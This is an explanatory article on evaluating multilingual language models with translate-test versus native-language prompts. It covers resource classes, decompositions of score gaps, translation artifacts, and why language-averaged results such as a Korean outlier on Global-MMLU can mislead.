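# Translate-Test and Native-Language Evaluation of Multilingual Models, and What Averages over Languages Hide

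## What are translate-test and native-language evaluation?

Translate-test and native-language evaluation are two ways of testing a language model on a task in a language other than English. In native-language evaluation, the model receives the task in that language. In translate-test, a machine translation system first translates the task into English, and the model works on the translation. Two methods are needed because most language models learn mainly from English text. *MEGA* (Ahuja, Diddee and colleagues, 2023) reports that English made up roughly 93% of the training text for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. A model may therefore be able to answer a question in English but get it wrong in Swahili.

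The same model often gets different scores from the two methods. Researchers also tend to test many languages at once and publish a single average, which can be high even when the model does badly in one or two languages.

### One question, three procedures

ARC-Easy is a collection of multiple-choice science questions from school exams for children aged about 8 to 13. One question reads, "Which of the following properties provides the best way to identify a mineral?" The options are hardness (the correct answer), shape, size and temperature. For *Uhura*, Bayes, Azime and colleagues (2024) had professional translators translate ARC-Easy questions into six African languages, including Swahili, and used the mineral question as a sample in the translators' instructions. Suppose a test includes the Swahili version of this question.

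In native-language evaluation, a program puts the Swahili question and its four Swahili options into a template, adds a short instruction and sends the resulting prompt to the model. The program then picks the final answer out of the model's reply, a step called answer extraction, and compares it with the answer key. The score is the share of questions the model gets right. The instruction need not be in Swahili, and in the sample prompt that Bayes and colleagues print, it is in English.

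In translate-test, an outside system, such as Google Translate or Meta's open translation model NLLB-200, first translates the Swahili question and options into English, and the language model receives only the translation. The answer key stays the same because the options keep their letters. The English may differ from the original, however, because a person translated the question into Swahili and a machine translated it back, and either translation can introduce errors. For example, Swahili uses one word, *ugumu*, for both hardness and difficulty. A system translating this option by itself might well return "difficulty" instead of "hardness", leaving the question with no good answer.

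In self-translate, the model under test does the translation. *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, which has two passes. The model first sees four example translations, each sentence labelled with the name of its language, and translates every part of the test item into English in the same way. It then receives that English text as an ordinary task. The method was introduced because a better score under translate-test might come from extra training data. An outside translation system has usually learned from large collections of paired sentences that the language model never saw. Self-translate uses no outside system, so this can't explain a gain.

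The names for these methods vary. *A Survey on Large Language Models with Multilingualism* (2024) uses "direct inference" for native-language evaluation and "pre-translation inference" for translate-test. The two can also be combined. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026) compares the original language and English with a mode that uses both.

### Where the names come from

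The vocabulary is older than the chatbots to which people now apply it. In the late 2010s a research team would take a model and train it on thousands of labelled examples of one task. If the model had already learned from raw text, this further training was called fine-tuning. The labelled examples were nearly always in English, so the team had to find some way of reaching other languages. Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification*, give short definitions of the three usual routes:

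- Zero-shot transfer: fine-tune a multilingual model on the English examples, then apply it directly to Swahili.
- Translate-train: machine-translate the English training examples into Swahili and the other target languages, and fine-tune the multilingual model on those as well.
- Translate-test: leave the training data in English, machine-translate the Swahili test into English, and run an English-only model on it.

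"Zero-shot" here means the model has had no labelled training examples in the target language. In work on prompted models, the term usually means the prompt contains no worked examples.

Researchers were translating test sets before the practice had a settled name. Agić and Schluter (2017), in *Baselines and test data for cross-lingual inference*, ran test sentences in Arabic, French, Russian and Spanish through Google Translate because one of their systems could only read English. The names "translate train" and "translate test" became standard a year later with the benchmark *XNLI* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018). The team collected 7,500 pairs of English sentences and hired translators to put them into 14 more languages, including French, Swahili and Urdu. For each pair, a system must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The team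 translated the sentences instead of writing new ones in each language to keep the material as similar as possible across languages, and they accepted that a translated corpus does not capture cultural differences.

On the Swahili part of XNLI, Conneau and colleagues' best translate-test system reached 61.8% accuracy and their best translate-train system 58.2%. A system that read the Swahili directly, through a sentence encoder aligned with the English one, reached 55.7%. The English score was 73.7%. They also noted that translate-train needs a separate classifier for every language, while translate-test has to translate every input it receives.

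*XTREME* (Hu, Ruder and colleagues, 2020) used the same terms for 40 languages and nine tasks. It focused on zero-shot transfer from English and reported the two translation methods as baselines. The comparison has a weakness that was common at the time, because the translate-test results came from BERT-Large, an English-only model, while the zero-shot results came from multilingual models such as mBERT. BERT-Large averaged 76.8% on XNLI and mBERT 65.4%, but nobody could tell from these two averages how much of the difference came from the input language and how much from the model.

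Prompted models removed that obstacle because they need no fine-tuning for a new task. They follow an instruction and perhaps a few worked examples in the prompt. A model can therefore take a question in Swahili and then in English with the same weights. *No One Fits All* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-v3.1 this way on Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of the broad English exam MMLU. The model answered 71.7% of the Swahili questions correctly, and 79.2% after machine translation into English.

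With prompting, the instruction, the worked examples and the test question can each be in a different language. Ahuja and colleagues wrote all their instructions in English and compared three arrangements of the rest: examples and question both in the target language, English examples with a question in the target language, and English examples with a question that Bing Translator had translated into English. When the examples were in English and the question was in Quechua or Haitian Creole, GPT-3.5-Turbo often generated a reply that it did not understand the language. It almost never did so when the examples were in the same language as the question. A native-language score therefore applies to one model with one particular prompt, and changing the prompt may be an easy way to raise a low score.

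### Two meanings of "native"

In this literature, "native" can refer either to the language in which the model receives a question or to the language in which the question was first written. Wu and colleagues label their untranslated condition "native", although its questions were first written in English. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) uses "native" for tests written in the target language, such as official Estonian school exams, and contrasts them with MMLU translated into Estonian with DeepL, so the model reads Estonian in both cases.

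The remaining combination is a question that began in the local language and reaches the model in English. *CulturALL* (2026), a test built around local situations, includes such a comparison between its original prompts and English translations of them. Any language other than English offers all four combinations:

| | Written in the language | Written in English, then translated into the language |
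|---|---|---|
| **Model receives it in the language** | Official Estonian school exams, in Estonian (Thellmann and colleagues) | MMLU in DeepL's Estonian translation (Thellmann and colleagues) |
| **Model receives it in English** | Questions about local situations, in English translation (*CulturALL*) | XNLI's Swahili sentences, machine-translated back into English (Conneau and colleagues) |

The rows of the table separate native-language evaluation from translate-test, and the columns separate natively written tests from translated ones. Most of the evidence comparing the two methods comes from the right-hand column, which covers translated tests, because little else is available. Etxaniz and colleagues point out that every dataset they used was a human translation and that natively written ones are scarce.

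A natively written question is not necessarily about local topics. About 14% of the Swedish questions that Thellmann and colleagues took from university entrance and medical licensing exams required culture-specific knowledge, compared with about 98% in a set of questions about Swedish people and events.

### Which languages are low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little digital text or labelled data for training, however many people speak it. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two unnamed official languages of different countries. One had about 29 million native speakers and two million Wikipedia articles, while the other had 18 million speakers and only 5,500 articles.

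"The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World" sorts about 2,500 languages into six classes by how much raw text and labelled data they have, and many later papers refer to these classes. It measures raw text by the number of Wikipedia pages, and labelled data by the number of datasets in the catalogues of the Linguistic Data Consortium and the European Language Resources Association.

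| Class | Joshi and colleagues' name | Languages | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | 2,191 | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Bora |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | 222 | Cherokee, Fijian, Bhojpuri |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | 19 | Swahili, Zulu, Amharic, Lao |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | about 28 | Indonesian, Bengali, Hebrew |
| 4 | The Underdogs | 18 | Russian, Korean, Dutch |
| 5 | The Winners | 7 | English, Spanish, Japanese |

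Joshi and colleagues treat classes 0 to 2 as the languages with limited data or none, which is a reasonable definition of "low-resource". Swahili then counts as low-resource, but it ranks above more than 2,400 other languages. A test whose lowest-resource language is Swahili leaves all of those out.

The classes date from 2020, and the amount of data available for a language changes over time. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) contains a newer classification under the same scheme. Other authors define their own groups, so "mid-resource" may mean different things in different papers. For example, Wu and colleagues put Korean in a middle group with Bengali and Indonesian, while Joshi and colleagues had placed it a class above the other two.

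### Parallel tests, gaps and averages

Comparing a model's Swahili with its English requires a parallel test, which has the same questions in every language. A recent example is *mmPISA-bench* (2026), which has questions from the international PISA school assessments in 43 languages. When the questions differ, the comparison can be badly misleading. TyDiQA-GoldP, one of the tasks in XTREME, has different questions and passages for each language, and a strong multilingual model scored lowest on it in English. Hu and colleagues suspected that some of the other languages had easier Wikipedia passages. Even a test designed to be parallel may lack some questions in some languages. Uhura's translators could skip questions they found too technical or unsuitable, and the translated test portion of ARC-Easy ended up with 509 questions in Northern Sotho and 300 in Zulu.

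On a parallel test, the gap to English is a simple subtraction:

gap to English = score in the language − score in English

The result is in percentage points, and it is negative when the model does worse than in English. (Hu and colleagues subtract the other way round, so that their "cross-lingual transfer gap" comes out positive, and they take the mean of the other languages first.) The worst gap is the largest shortfall among the languages tested. The average over languages, also called the macro-average, is the plain mean of the scores:

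average = (score₁ + score₂ + … + scoreₙ) / n

For example, in Bayes and colleagues' results, o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model, scored 99.5% on ARC-Easy in English and 96.4% in Swahili, a gap of −3.1 points. Its lowest score was 89.0%, in Amharic, so its worst gap was −10.5 points. Its average over the six African languages was 92.4%. Including English would have raised the average to 93.4%, which is one reason to check which languages an average includes. The mean is unweighted, so Northern Sotho, with 4.6 million speakers, counts as much as Hausa, with 54 million.

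### A way to build products and a way to study models

Translate-test began as a practical method. A company that wants to answer customers in Swahili can translate their questions into English for an English-language model. It cares whether the customer gets a correct answer, how long that takes and how much it costs, not which component deserves the credit. The company also has to translate the answer back into Swahili, a step that multiple-choice scores don't measure. *A Survey on Large Language Models with Multilingualism* notes that the method requires a good translation service, which most languages lack. A company also doesn't have to use one method for every question. Wu and colleagues trained a small program to pick the better of the two methods' answers for each question, which requires running the model both ways every time.

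Researchers who use translate-test to study the model need to be stricter, because the translation system is now a source of error. Artetxe and colleagues kept one English model fixed and changed only the translations of the XNLI test. The model scored 76.8% with the translations distributed with the benchmark, 79.9% with those from a newer system, NLLB, and 83.8% after they adapted NLLB to the task and had it translate each example as a whole. A company could rightly count the seven-point gain as an improvement, but a researcher who used the first score to measure the model's ability in English would have underestimated it by seven points.

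Anyone reporting a translate-test score as a measurement must therefore name the translation system, and should use identical translations when comparing models. Translate-test is not available for some languages and tasks. Artetxe and colleagues left Quechua out of one benchmark because NLLB does not cover it. Ahuja and colleagues did not run translate-test on tasks where the answer is a stretch of the original text, because the marked words no longer line up with anything in the English after translation.

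## What does the difference between the two scores measure?

A model's translate-test score minus its native-language score measures how much the model loses by working in the language minus how much it loses through translation. A model with weak Swahili scores higher with translation if the translator's mistakes lower its score less than its own mistakes in Swahili do. To work out the size of either loss, a reader also needs the model's score on the English original.

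### Two losses and one difference

Take a parallel test and give it to the same model three times. E is the score on the English questions, N is the score on the same questions in Swahili, and T is the score after a machine has translated the Swahili questions into English. Then:

T − N = (E − N) − (E − T)

The first bracket is the loss from working in Swahili, which is the gap to English with its sign reversed. The second bracket is the loss from translation. If E is 92, N is 75 and T is 84, the model loses 17 points by working in Swahili and 8 points by working from a translation. Translate-test therefore scores 9 points higher, recovering a little over half of the 17 points.

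The equation is always true, because E cancels out. For the same reason, small losses and large losses can produce the same difference. If N were 50 and T were 59, translate-test would still be 9 points ahead, but the losses would be 42 and 33 points and neither method would be very useful. A difference of zero could mean that N and T are both close to 92 or that both are far below it.

The same totals can also come from different results on individual questions. With 100 questions and the scores above, the model might answer 70 correctly both ways, 5 only in Swahili and 14 only in translation. Or it might answer 59 correctly both ways, 16 only in Swahili and 25 only in translation. The difference is 9 points in both cases, but switching to translation loses 5 correct answers in the first and 16 in the second. The 95% margin of error for the difference is also larger in the second case, at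 about 12 points either way compared with about 8 in the first.

Publishing the counts for each combination solves this. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) does so for a small open model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, on school mathematics problems in English and Chinese. After further training on the Chinese problems, the model solved 79.7% of the test problems in both languages, 9.9% only in English and 3–4% only in Chinese.

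### What has to stay the same

E − N measures the loss caused by language only if nothing else changes between the two runs. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) describes an experiment that comes close to meeting this condition. Five models answered questions about articles professionally translated from English. The questions, the reference answers and the models' replies were always in English, so only the language of the article changed.

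On the harder questions, the models scored 0.456 with the English article, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how many words a reply shares with the reference answer. The average over 16 target languages, most of them low-resource, was 0.077 lower. But the score was 0.061 lower even for Portuguese, which has plenty of training data, and the gap for Swahili was smaller than that. Some of the English advantage may come from the scoring, because a model that reads the English article can copy the words of the English reference answer.

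In most tests, the question and the options are also in Swahili, and the model often replies in Swahili. E − N then combines mistakes in reading, reasoning and writing the answer, along with any failures of answer extraction.

The human translation of the test adds another complication. Suppose a translator spoiled some questions when putting them into Swahili, which costs the model c points. Both N and T start from the Swahili version, so both lose those points, while E does not:

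- E − N = loss from the language + c
- E − T = loss from machine translation + c
- T − N = loss from the language − loss from machine translation

The fault in a spoiled question cancels out of T − N, unless the machine translation happens to repair it. T − N can therefore be more trustworthy than either loss alone.

### Five sources of loss

In 2023, Artetxe and colleagues split the losses further. They used XLM-R, which covers 100 languages, and RoBERTa, its English-only counterpart. Both models need fine-tuning for each task.

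Translate-test can lose points because the translation drops information the model needs, or because it keeps the information but reads differently from the original English the model was trained on. Artetxe and colleagues call the second problem distribution shift.

A multilingual model that trains on English examples and reads Swahili directly may have three other weaknesses. It may handle English less well than an English-only model does (source representation quality). It may handle Swahili less well than English (target representation quality). And what it learned from the English examples may not carry over to Swahili, even if it handles both languages well (misalignment).

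To estimate these five losses, Artetxe and colleagues took an English training set and an English test set, machine-translated both into a target language, and translated the results back into English. This gave them three versions of each set: original, translated and back-translated. In the table, acc(A, B) is the accuracy of XLM-R after training on version A and testing on version B. The example uses invented accuracies:

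- acc(original, original) = 90, and 92 for RoBERTa
- acc(back, back) = 84
- acc(original, back) = 80
- acc(translated, translated) = 82
- acc(original, translated) = 78

| Source of loss | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information lost in translation | [acc(original, original) − acc(back, back)] / 2 | (90 − 84) / 2 = 3 |
| Distribution shift | [acc(back, back) − acc(original, back)] / 2 | (84 − 80) / 2 = 2 |
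| Source representation quality | RoBERTa's acc(original, original) − XLM-R's acc(original, original) | 92 − 90 = 2 |
| Target representation quality | acc(original, original) − acc(translated, translated) − information lost | 90 − 82 − 3 = 5 |
| Misalignment | acc(translated, translated) − acc(original, translated) − distribution shift | 82 − 78 − 2 = 2 |

The formulas for information lost and distribution shift divide by two because back-translated text goes through the translation system twice, once into the language and once out of it, while a translate-test question goes through only once. Artetxe and colleagues assume that both translations degrade the text equally.

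Each comparison isolates one cause of a lower score. When the training and test sets are both back-translated, they match in style, so a lower score must come from information lost in translation. When only the test set is back-translated, the score falls further because the styles no longer match. The formulas for target representation quality and misalignment each subtract a translation loss because the target-language text in this experiment was machine-translated.

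In the example, translate-test loses 3 + 2 = 5 points (E − T in the earlier equation), while XLM-R reading the language directly loses 2 + 5 + 2 = 9 points (E − N) compared with RoBERTa in English. Translate-test is therefore 4 points ahead. If both tests use the same model, source representation quality drops out of the difference, because there is no switch to an English-only model.

Distribution shift and both kinds of representation quality affect translate-train, but misalignment does not, because the model trains and tests in the same language.

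The method's weak point is its assumption that both translation steps lower the score equally. Translating into Malagasy may well be harder than translating out of it. Suppose translating into Malagasy lowers the score by 4 points and translating back lowers it by 2. The formula would assign a loss of 3 points to each step, so it would overstate the loss in translate-test and the loss from target representation quality by one point each.

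### What differed between tasks

Artetxe and colleagues applied these formulas to six tasks and 15 target languages. Five languages were high-resource and related to English, such as German and French; five were high-resource but unrelated, such as Japanese and Arabic; and five were low-resource (Malagasy, Oromo, Javanese, Uyghur and Odia). The experiment needed only English data, because the translation system produced the rest.

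Translation did the most harm on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Its technical terms are hard to translate, and its answer options often make little sense out of context. Translation did little harm on XStoryCloze, where the model picks the right ending for a story of four short sentences.

The quality of the model's representations mattered most on tasks that need common sense or factual knowledge. On XStoryCloze, the largest loss came from source representation quality. On MARC, where the model guesses the star rating of an Amazon review, it made no difference. The loss from target representation quality rose sharply in low-resource languages. Misalignment caused little loss on most tasks.

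This explains why no method won everywhere. Using an English-only model helps a lot on stories but hardly at all on reviews, where translation errors outweigh the benefit. The main results show the same pattern. They are accuracies in percent, averaged over the languages of each multilingual test. The translate-test columns use an improved version with adapted translations and training data. DeBERTa is a stronger English-only model than RoBERTa.

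| Task | XLM-R, zero-shot | XLM-R, translate-train | RoBERTa, translate-test | DeBERTa, translate-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI (does one sentence imply the other?) | 80.1 | 84.3 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| PAWS-X (do two sentences mean the same?) | 87.1 | 90.7 | 89.3 | 90.3 |
| MARC (star ratings of reviews) | 60.6 | 60.8 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| XCOPA (causes and effects) | 69.1 | 67.6 | 75.7 | 81.3 |
| XStoryCloze (story endings) | 84.6 | 86.7 | 91.2 | 93.8 |
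| EXAMS (high-school exams) | 36.0 | 35.2 | 36.4 | 46.0 |

Translate-test won four of the six tasks. With DeBERTa it was 13.7 points ahead of translate-train on XCOPA, and 1.6 points behind on MARC.

Much of that lead comes from using English-only models. When Artetxe and colleagues used XLM-R for both methods, translate-test averaged 70.8% over the six tasks and translate-train 70.9%. Replacing XLM-R with RoBERTa raised the translate-test average to 72.9%, and DeBERTa raised it to 76.2%. On EXAMS, nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa. These results are dated, since they come from small models that needed fine-tuning.

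### How better translation reversed the result on XNLI

For several years, translate-test looked like the worst option on XNLI. *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) lists the best results up to then, in which RoBERTa with translate-test averaged 77.8%, behind XLM-R with zero-shot transfer (80.1%) and with translate-train (82.4%). *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019), which introduced XLM-R, notes that the translations were the official ones that come with XNLI. A weak translation system alone could therefore have produced the low score.

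*Modelling Latent Translations for Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Ponti, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2021) tested this by keeping RoBERTa and changing the translation system. Translate-test averaged 71.4% with mBART, 78.3% with Marian and 82.0% with Google's system, against 80.0% for XLM-R reading the languages directly. These averages don't cover exactly the same languages, because mBART and Marian lack some of them, but all three systems cover Thai. On the Thai sentences, XLM-R scored 76.9%, while translate-test scored 45.3% with mBART, 74.1% with Marian and 77.4% with Google's system. T − N was therefore about −32, −3 and +0.5 points, respectively.

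The 2023 paper's improved translate-test reached 85.9% on XNLI with RoBERTa, 8.1 points above the old result and ahead of translate-train. Switching from the official translations to NLLB's raised translate-test by 3.1 points but translate-train by only 0.2. Translate-train is less sensitive to translation quality because the model still reads every test question in its own language, so a bad translation can't remove information from the test.

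The official translations were not always worse. On XCOPA, translate-test scored 75.9% with them and 72.9% with translations from the unadapted NLLB. Earlier researchers had found that translate-test was the best method on XCOPA and the worst on XNLI, and Artetxe and colleagues attribute part of this contradiction to the quality of the official translations.

The translator matters at least as much in low-resource languages. *To Translate or Not to Translate* (Ebing and Glavaš, 2023) compared NLLB with Google Translate on the same task as XNLI in Aymara, Guarani and Quechua, three Indigenous languages of the Americas. Switching to Google Translate raised the translate-test score from 53.1% to 63.6%, but the translate-train score only from 62.9% to 63.1%. Translate-test went from clearly worse than translate-train to slightly better, although the English model stayed the same.

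A negative T − N is therefore weak evidence that a model works well in a language, because it may only show that one particular translation system works badly.

### Original English and translated English

A translation can keep all the information and still lower the score. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre traced one cause to the XNLI translators, who worked on the two sentences of each pair separately. For example, the translators might choose different words for "shop" in the pair "The shop closes at noon" and "The shop is not open all day". When the pair is translated back into English, one sentence may then say "shop" and the other "store".

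Models for this task tend to guess that the first sentence implies the second when the two share many words. Translating the two sentences separately removes some of those shared words. Implication is the right answer for a third of the XNLI pairs, but XLM-R, after training on original English, chose it for only 27.0% of the pairs in other languages.

Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre translated the English training examples into Finnish or Spanish and back into English, so that the training text had the same flaws as the test text. On the XNLI development set, training on the examples translated through Finnish raised RoBERTa's translate-test average from 77.7% to 82.3%, and its Swahili score from 67.2% to 73.5%. The number of training examples stayed the same, so extra data can't explain the improvement.

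In another experiment, XLM-R averaged 80.5% on machine-translated English after training on machine-translated Finnish, and 77.9% after training on original English. Switching from original to translated text lowered its score more than switching languages did.

If translation is the cause, round-trip training should not help on text that nobody has translated. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre checked this by having native speakers write a similar test of 2,490 pairs in Spanish. Round-trip training made no clear difference on the original Spanish. XLM-R scored 81.0% without it and 80.8% or 81.4% with it, depending on the intermediate language. On a machine translation of the same pairs into English, round-trip training raised RoBERTa's score from 79.0% to 80.5%.

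The remedy also lowered some scores. On an English test designed to mislead models that rely on shared words, the Finnish round trip raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 64.9% to 80.6%. But its accuracy fell from 72.9% to 56.6% on pairs that depend on opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", and also fell on numerical reasoning.

Later results mostly support the remedy. In 2023, Artetxe and colleagues improved translate-test on five of their six tasks by adding round-trip examples to the training data. This is weaker evidence about the cause, because they also kept the original examples and so trained on more data. Ebing and Glavaš raised RoBERTa from 53.1% to 62.4% on their Indigenous American languages in a similar way, but saw no gain in finding names in African-language text.

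On XNLI, part of the loss E − T comes from the unfamiliar style of translated English. Part of the loss E − N has a similar cause, because the English test is original text and every other version is a translation. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre concluded that researchers had overestimated the gap between English and other languages on XNLI.

A prompted model may be less sensitive to this mismatch because it has not learned the task from one narrow set of English examples. Researchers can measure the effect by translating the English original into the test language and back, then scoring the model on the result.

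### Splitting the loss in a reasoning model

A reasoning model writes out its intermediate steps before it answers, usually in English whatever the language of the question. In *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) divide this process into three stages: understanding the question, reasoning about it, and writing the answer in the original language.

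They tested the stages by repairing them one at a time. To repair understanding, they inserted the test's own English version of the question at the start of the model's reasoning. To bypass the writing stage, they took the answer from the reasoning instead of from the final reply. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, produced these scores on a set of 125 mathematics problems:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
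| English question, no repair | 96.5% |
| Swahili question, no repair | 29.3% |
| Swahili question, answer taken from the reasoning | 31.7% |
| Swahili question, English version inserted | 88.0% |
| Swahili question, both repairs | 90.1% |

The total gap is 67.2 points. Repairing understanding adds 58.7 points when done first and 58.4 when done second, and Kang and colleagues take the average. By this method, understanding accounts for about 58.6 points of the gap and writing the answer for about 2.3. Kang and colleagues attribute the remaining 6.4 points to reasoning, although this remainder includes anything else the two repairs didn't fix.

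They also replaced the test's own English version with a machine translation, and the model scored 85.3%. Imperfect translation therefore lowered the score by only about 2.7 points, while misreading the Swahili had lowered it by more than 50. The Swahili question stays in the prompt, so this is not pure translate-test, but comparing a machine translation with a reference translation works just as well.

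### Reading a pair of scores

A model with a low native-language score may understand the question and know the answer but give it less consistently. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an Indian organisation founded in 1992, whose only Wikipedia article is in Hindi. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the right year when asked in Hindi. In other languages its answers varied widely but centred on the right year. Taking the most common of ten answers reduced the differences between languages on both of the paper's tests. If taking the most common answer raises a low native-language score, the problem is at least partly inconsistency.

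A high native-language score with a low translated one suggests that translation errors lowered the second score. When Ebing and Glavaš used NLLB on languages it doesn't support, by treating each as its closest supported relative, translate-test averaged 46.3% over three tasks, compared with 54.1% for XLM-R reading the languages directly. A reasoning model can also mistranslate a question itself, without an outside translator. In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) studied the wrong answers that one such model gave to mathematics problems when it reasoned in English. A second model, used as a judge, attributed 77% of the wrong answers in low-resource languages to mistranslation of the question, compared with 30% in high-resource languages.

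When both scores are high, the model may have seen the material during training. da Silva and Eicher checked for this by comparing articles from before and after each model's training cutoff. The gap to English was slightly larger on the newer articles, so memorization is unlikely to explain the gap.

The table summarizes these checks. "High" means close to the model's English score on the same test, and "low" means well below it, except where the English score is also low.

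| Native-language score | Translate-test score | Likely causes | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The model misreads the language, answers inconsistently, or replies in a form that answer extraction can't handle. | Add a reference translation to the original question. Take the most common of ten answers. Read a sample of replies. |
| Low | Low | The task is too hard in any language, the test questions are faulty, or both the model and the translator are weak in the language. | Look at the English score first. If it is high, ask a bilingual person to translate the questions into English again. A much better score points to the translation system; a score that stays low points to the questions. |
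| High | Low | The translator doesn't support the language, loses information, or produces English that the model handles badly. | Try another translation system. Translate each question together with its options. Read the questions that the model gets right only in the original language. |
| High | High | The model and the translator both handle the language well, the test is too easy, or the model has seen the questions before. | Use harder questions, or material from after the training cutoff. For reading tests, remove the passage and see whether the score falls. |

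## When does translating into English raise the score?

Translating a question into English raises a model's score most in the languages it reads worst, and hardly at all in languages where it already scores close to its English level. The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. In a recent comparison across ten languages, English instructions alone produced nearly the same gain as translation.

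### Early results with prompted models

*Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (Shi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2022) introduced MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school mathematics problems that professional translators put into ten languages. Shi and colleagues gave the problems to GPT-3 and to PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. In one condition the models wrote out their steps in the language of the problem. In another they read the same problem but wrote the steps in English. In the translate-test condition, Google Translate put the problem into English and the models worked entirely in English. These are the average accuracies over the ten languages, in percent, with English left out:

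| Model | Steps in the language | Steps in English | Problem translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 23.7 | 29.2 | 44.8 |
| PaLM | 46.7 | 50.1 | 54.2 |

GPT-3 gained 21 points from translation and PaLM gained 7.5. In Telugu, GPT-3 went from 0.4% to 42.8%, while PaLM went from 45.6% to 49.6%. In Thai, PaLM did slightly better without translation. PaLM was the stronger model, and English made up a smaller share of its training text (78%). The experiment also separated the effect of reasoning in English from the effect of translating the question, which translate-test combines. The middle column shows a gain from English reasoning when the question stays in the original language.

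Etxaniz and colleagues found that all seven of their main models scored higher on average with self-translate, in which the model translates the question into English itself, than with the original text. The gains were small, from 0.3 points for the smallest XGLM model to 3.5 for LLaMA-30B, the largest model they tested. Google Translate therefore cannot explain all of the benefit of translation, and the models had abilities in English that they did not fully use when the same question came in another language.

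Among the largest models, self-translate helped high-resource languages more than low-resource ones, whereas an outside translator usually helps low-resource languages more. A model can only translate a language it already reads fairly well. NLLB's translations gave higher scores than the models' own, although the difference was smaller for larger models.

### Ten languages on Global-MMLU

Wu and colleagues published a larger comparison in April 2026. Their "translate" prompt contains the original question and an English instruction to translate it and then answer in the same reply. This is a form of self-translate, except that the model can still refer to the original. Their "native" prompt has the question and instructions in the same language, with the instructions translated by Google Translate. Another prompt combines the question in its original language with English instructions that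 don't include translating it.

The table shows each prompt's accuracy, in percent, on a part of Global-MMLU whose questions are labeled for cultural content. The last two columns show how much translation gained over each of the other prompts.

| Language | Native instructions | English instructions | Translate | Gain over native instructions | Gain over English instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
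| Chinese | 88.2 | 88.8 | 87.5 | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| Spanish | 89.4 | 89.3 | 89.0 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| German | 88.2 | 88.6 | 88.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Hindi | 84.6 | 85.7 | 86.2 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| Bengali | 83.1 | 85.4 | 85.8 | +2.7 | +0.4 |
| Indonesian | 88.0 | 88.2 | 88.4 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Korean | 36.7 | 86.6 | 86.6 | +49.9 | 0.0 |
| Sinhala | 75.3 | 80.8 | 82.7 | +7.4 | +1.9 |
| Swahili | 75.5 | 79.6 | 81.0 | +5.5 | +1.4 |
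| Yoruba | 45.2 | 64.4 | 64.0 | +18.8 | −0.4 |
| **Average** | 75.4 | 83.7 | 84.0 | +8.5 | +0.2 |
| **Average without Korean** | 79.7 | 83.4 | 83.7 | +3.9 | +0.2 |

(The gains in the bottom two rows come from unrounded averages.)

The original table's caption names Llama-3.3-70B as the model, but it was almost certainly DeepSeek-V3.1. In the paper's fuller results, DeepSeek scores 36.1% in Korean and 39.0% in Yoruba with native instructions, while Llama scores 60.5% and 23.9%. The table's scores of 36.7% in Korean and 45.2% in Yoruba are much closer to DeepSeek's, and its scores in the other languages also match DeepSeek's better.

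Translation scores 8.5 points higher than native instructions on average across the ten languages, but few of them gain nearly that much, and the median gain is about 2 points. Korean gains 49.9 points, which adds 5.0 points to the average. Yoruba adds 1.9, and the other eight languages together add 1.7.

Llama's results on MMLU-ProX, a harder test with up to ten options per question, are an even clearer case. Llama averaged 53.6% with native instructions and 53.9% with translation, but translation lowered its score in seven of the nine languages, by as much as 6.7 points in German. Gains of 15.8 points in Korean and 17.4 in Yoruba made up for these losses. Without Korean, the average with translation would have been 1.6 points lower than with native instructions.

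### Why the Korean score is probably wrong

Wu and colleagues' explanation for the Korean result, "severe underrepresentation in training", is hard to believe because the same model scored 83.1% in Bengali and 75.3% in Sinhala. The model could also read the Korean questions, since it answered 86.6% of them correctly when only the instructions were in English.

Wu and colleagues also tried a longer native-language template, which asks the model to plan a strategy before answering. With it, the Korean score was 77.6%, 41 points higher than with the shorter one. Both native templates still average 75.4% over the ten languages, because the longer one did worse in most other languages.

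Tests by other researchers also suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1 can read Korean. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) compares a new model trained on Korean and English with its competitors, including DeepSeek-V3.1 in the same reasoning mode that Wu and colleagues used. DeepSeek scored 76.5% on KMMLU, a large Korean exam, and 84.5% on CLIcK, a Korean knowledge test. These tests have different questions from Global-MMLU, but a model that couldn't read Korean would fail them as well.

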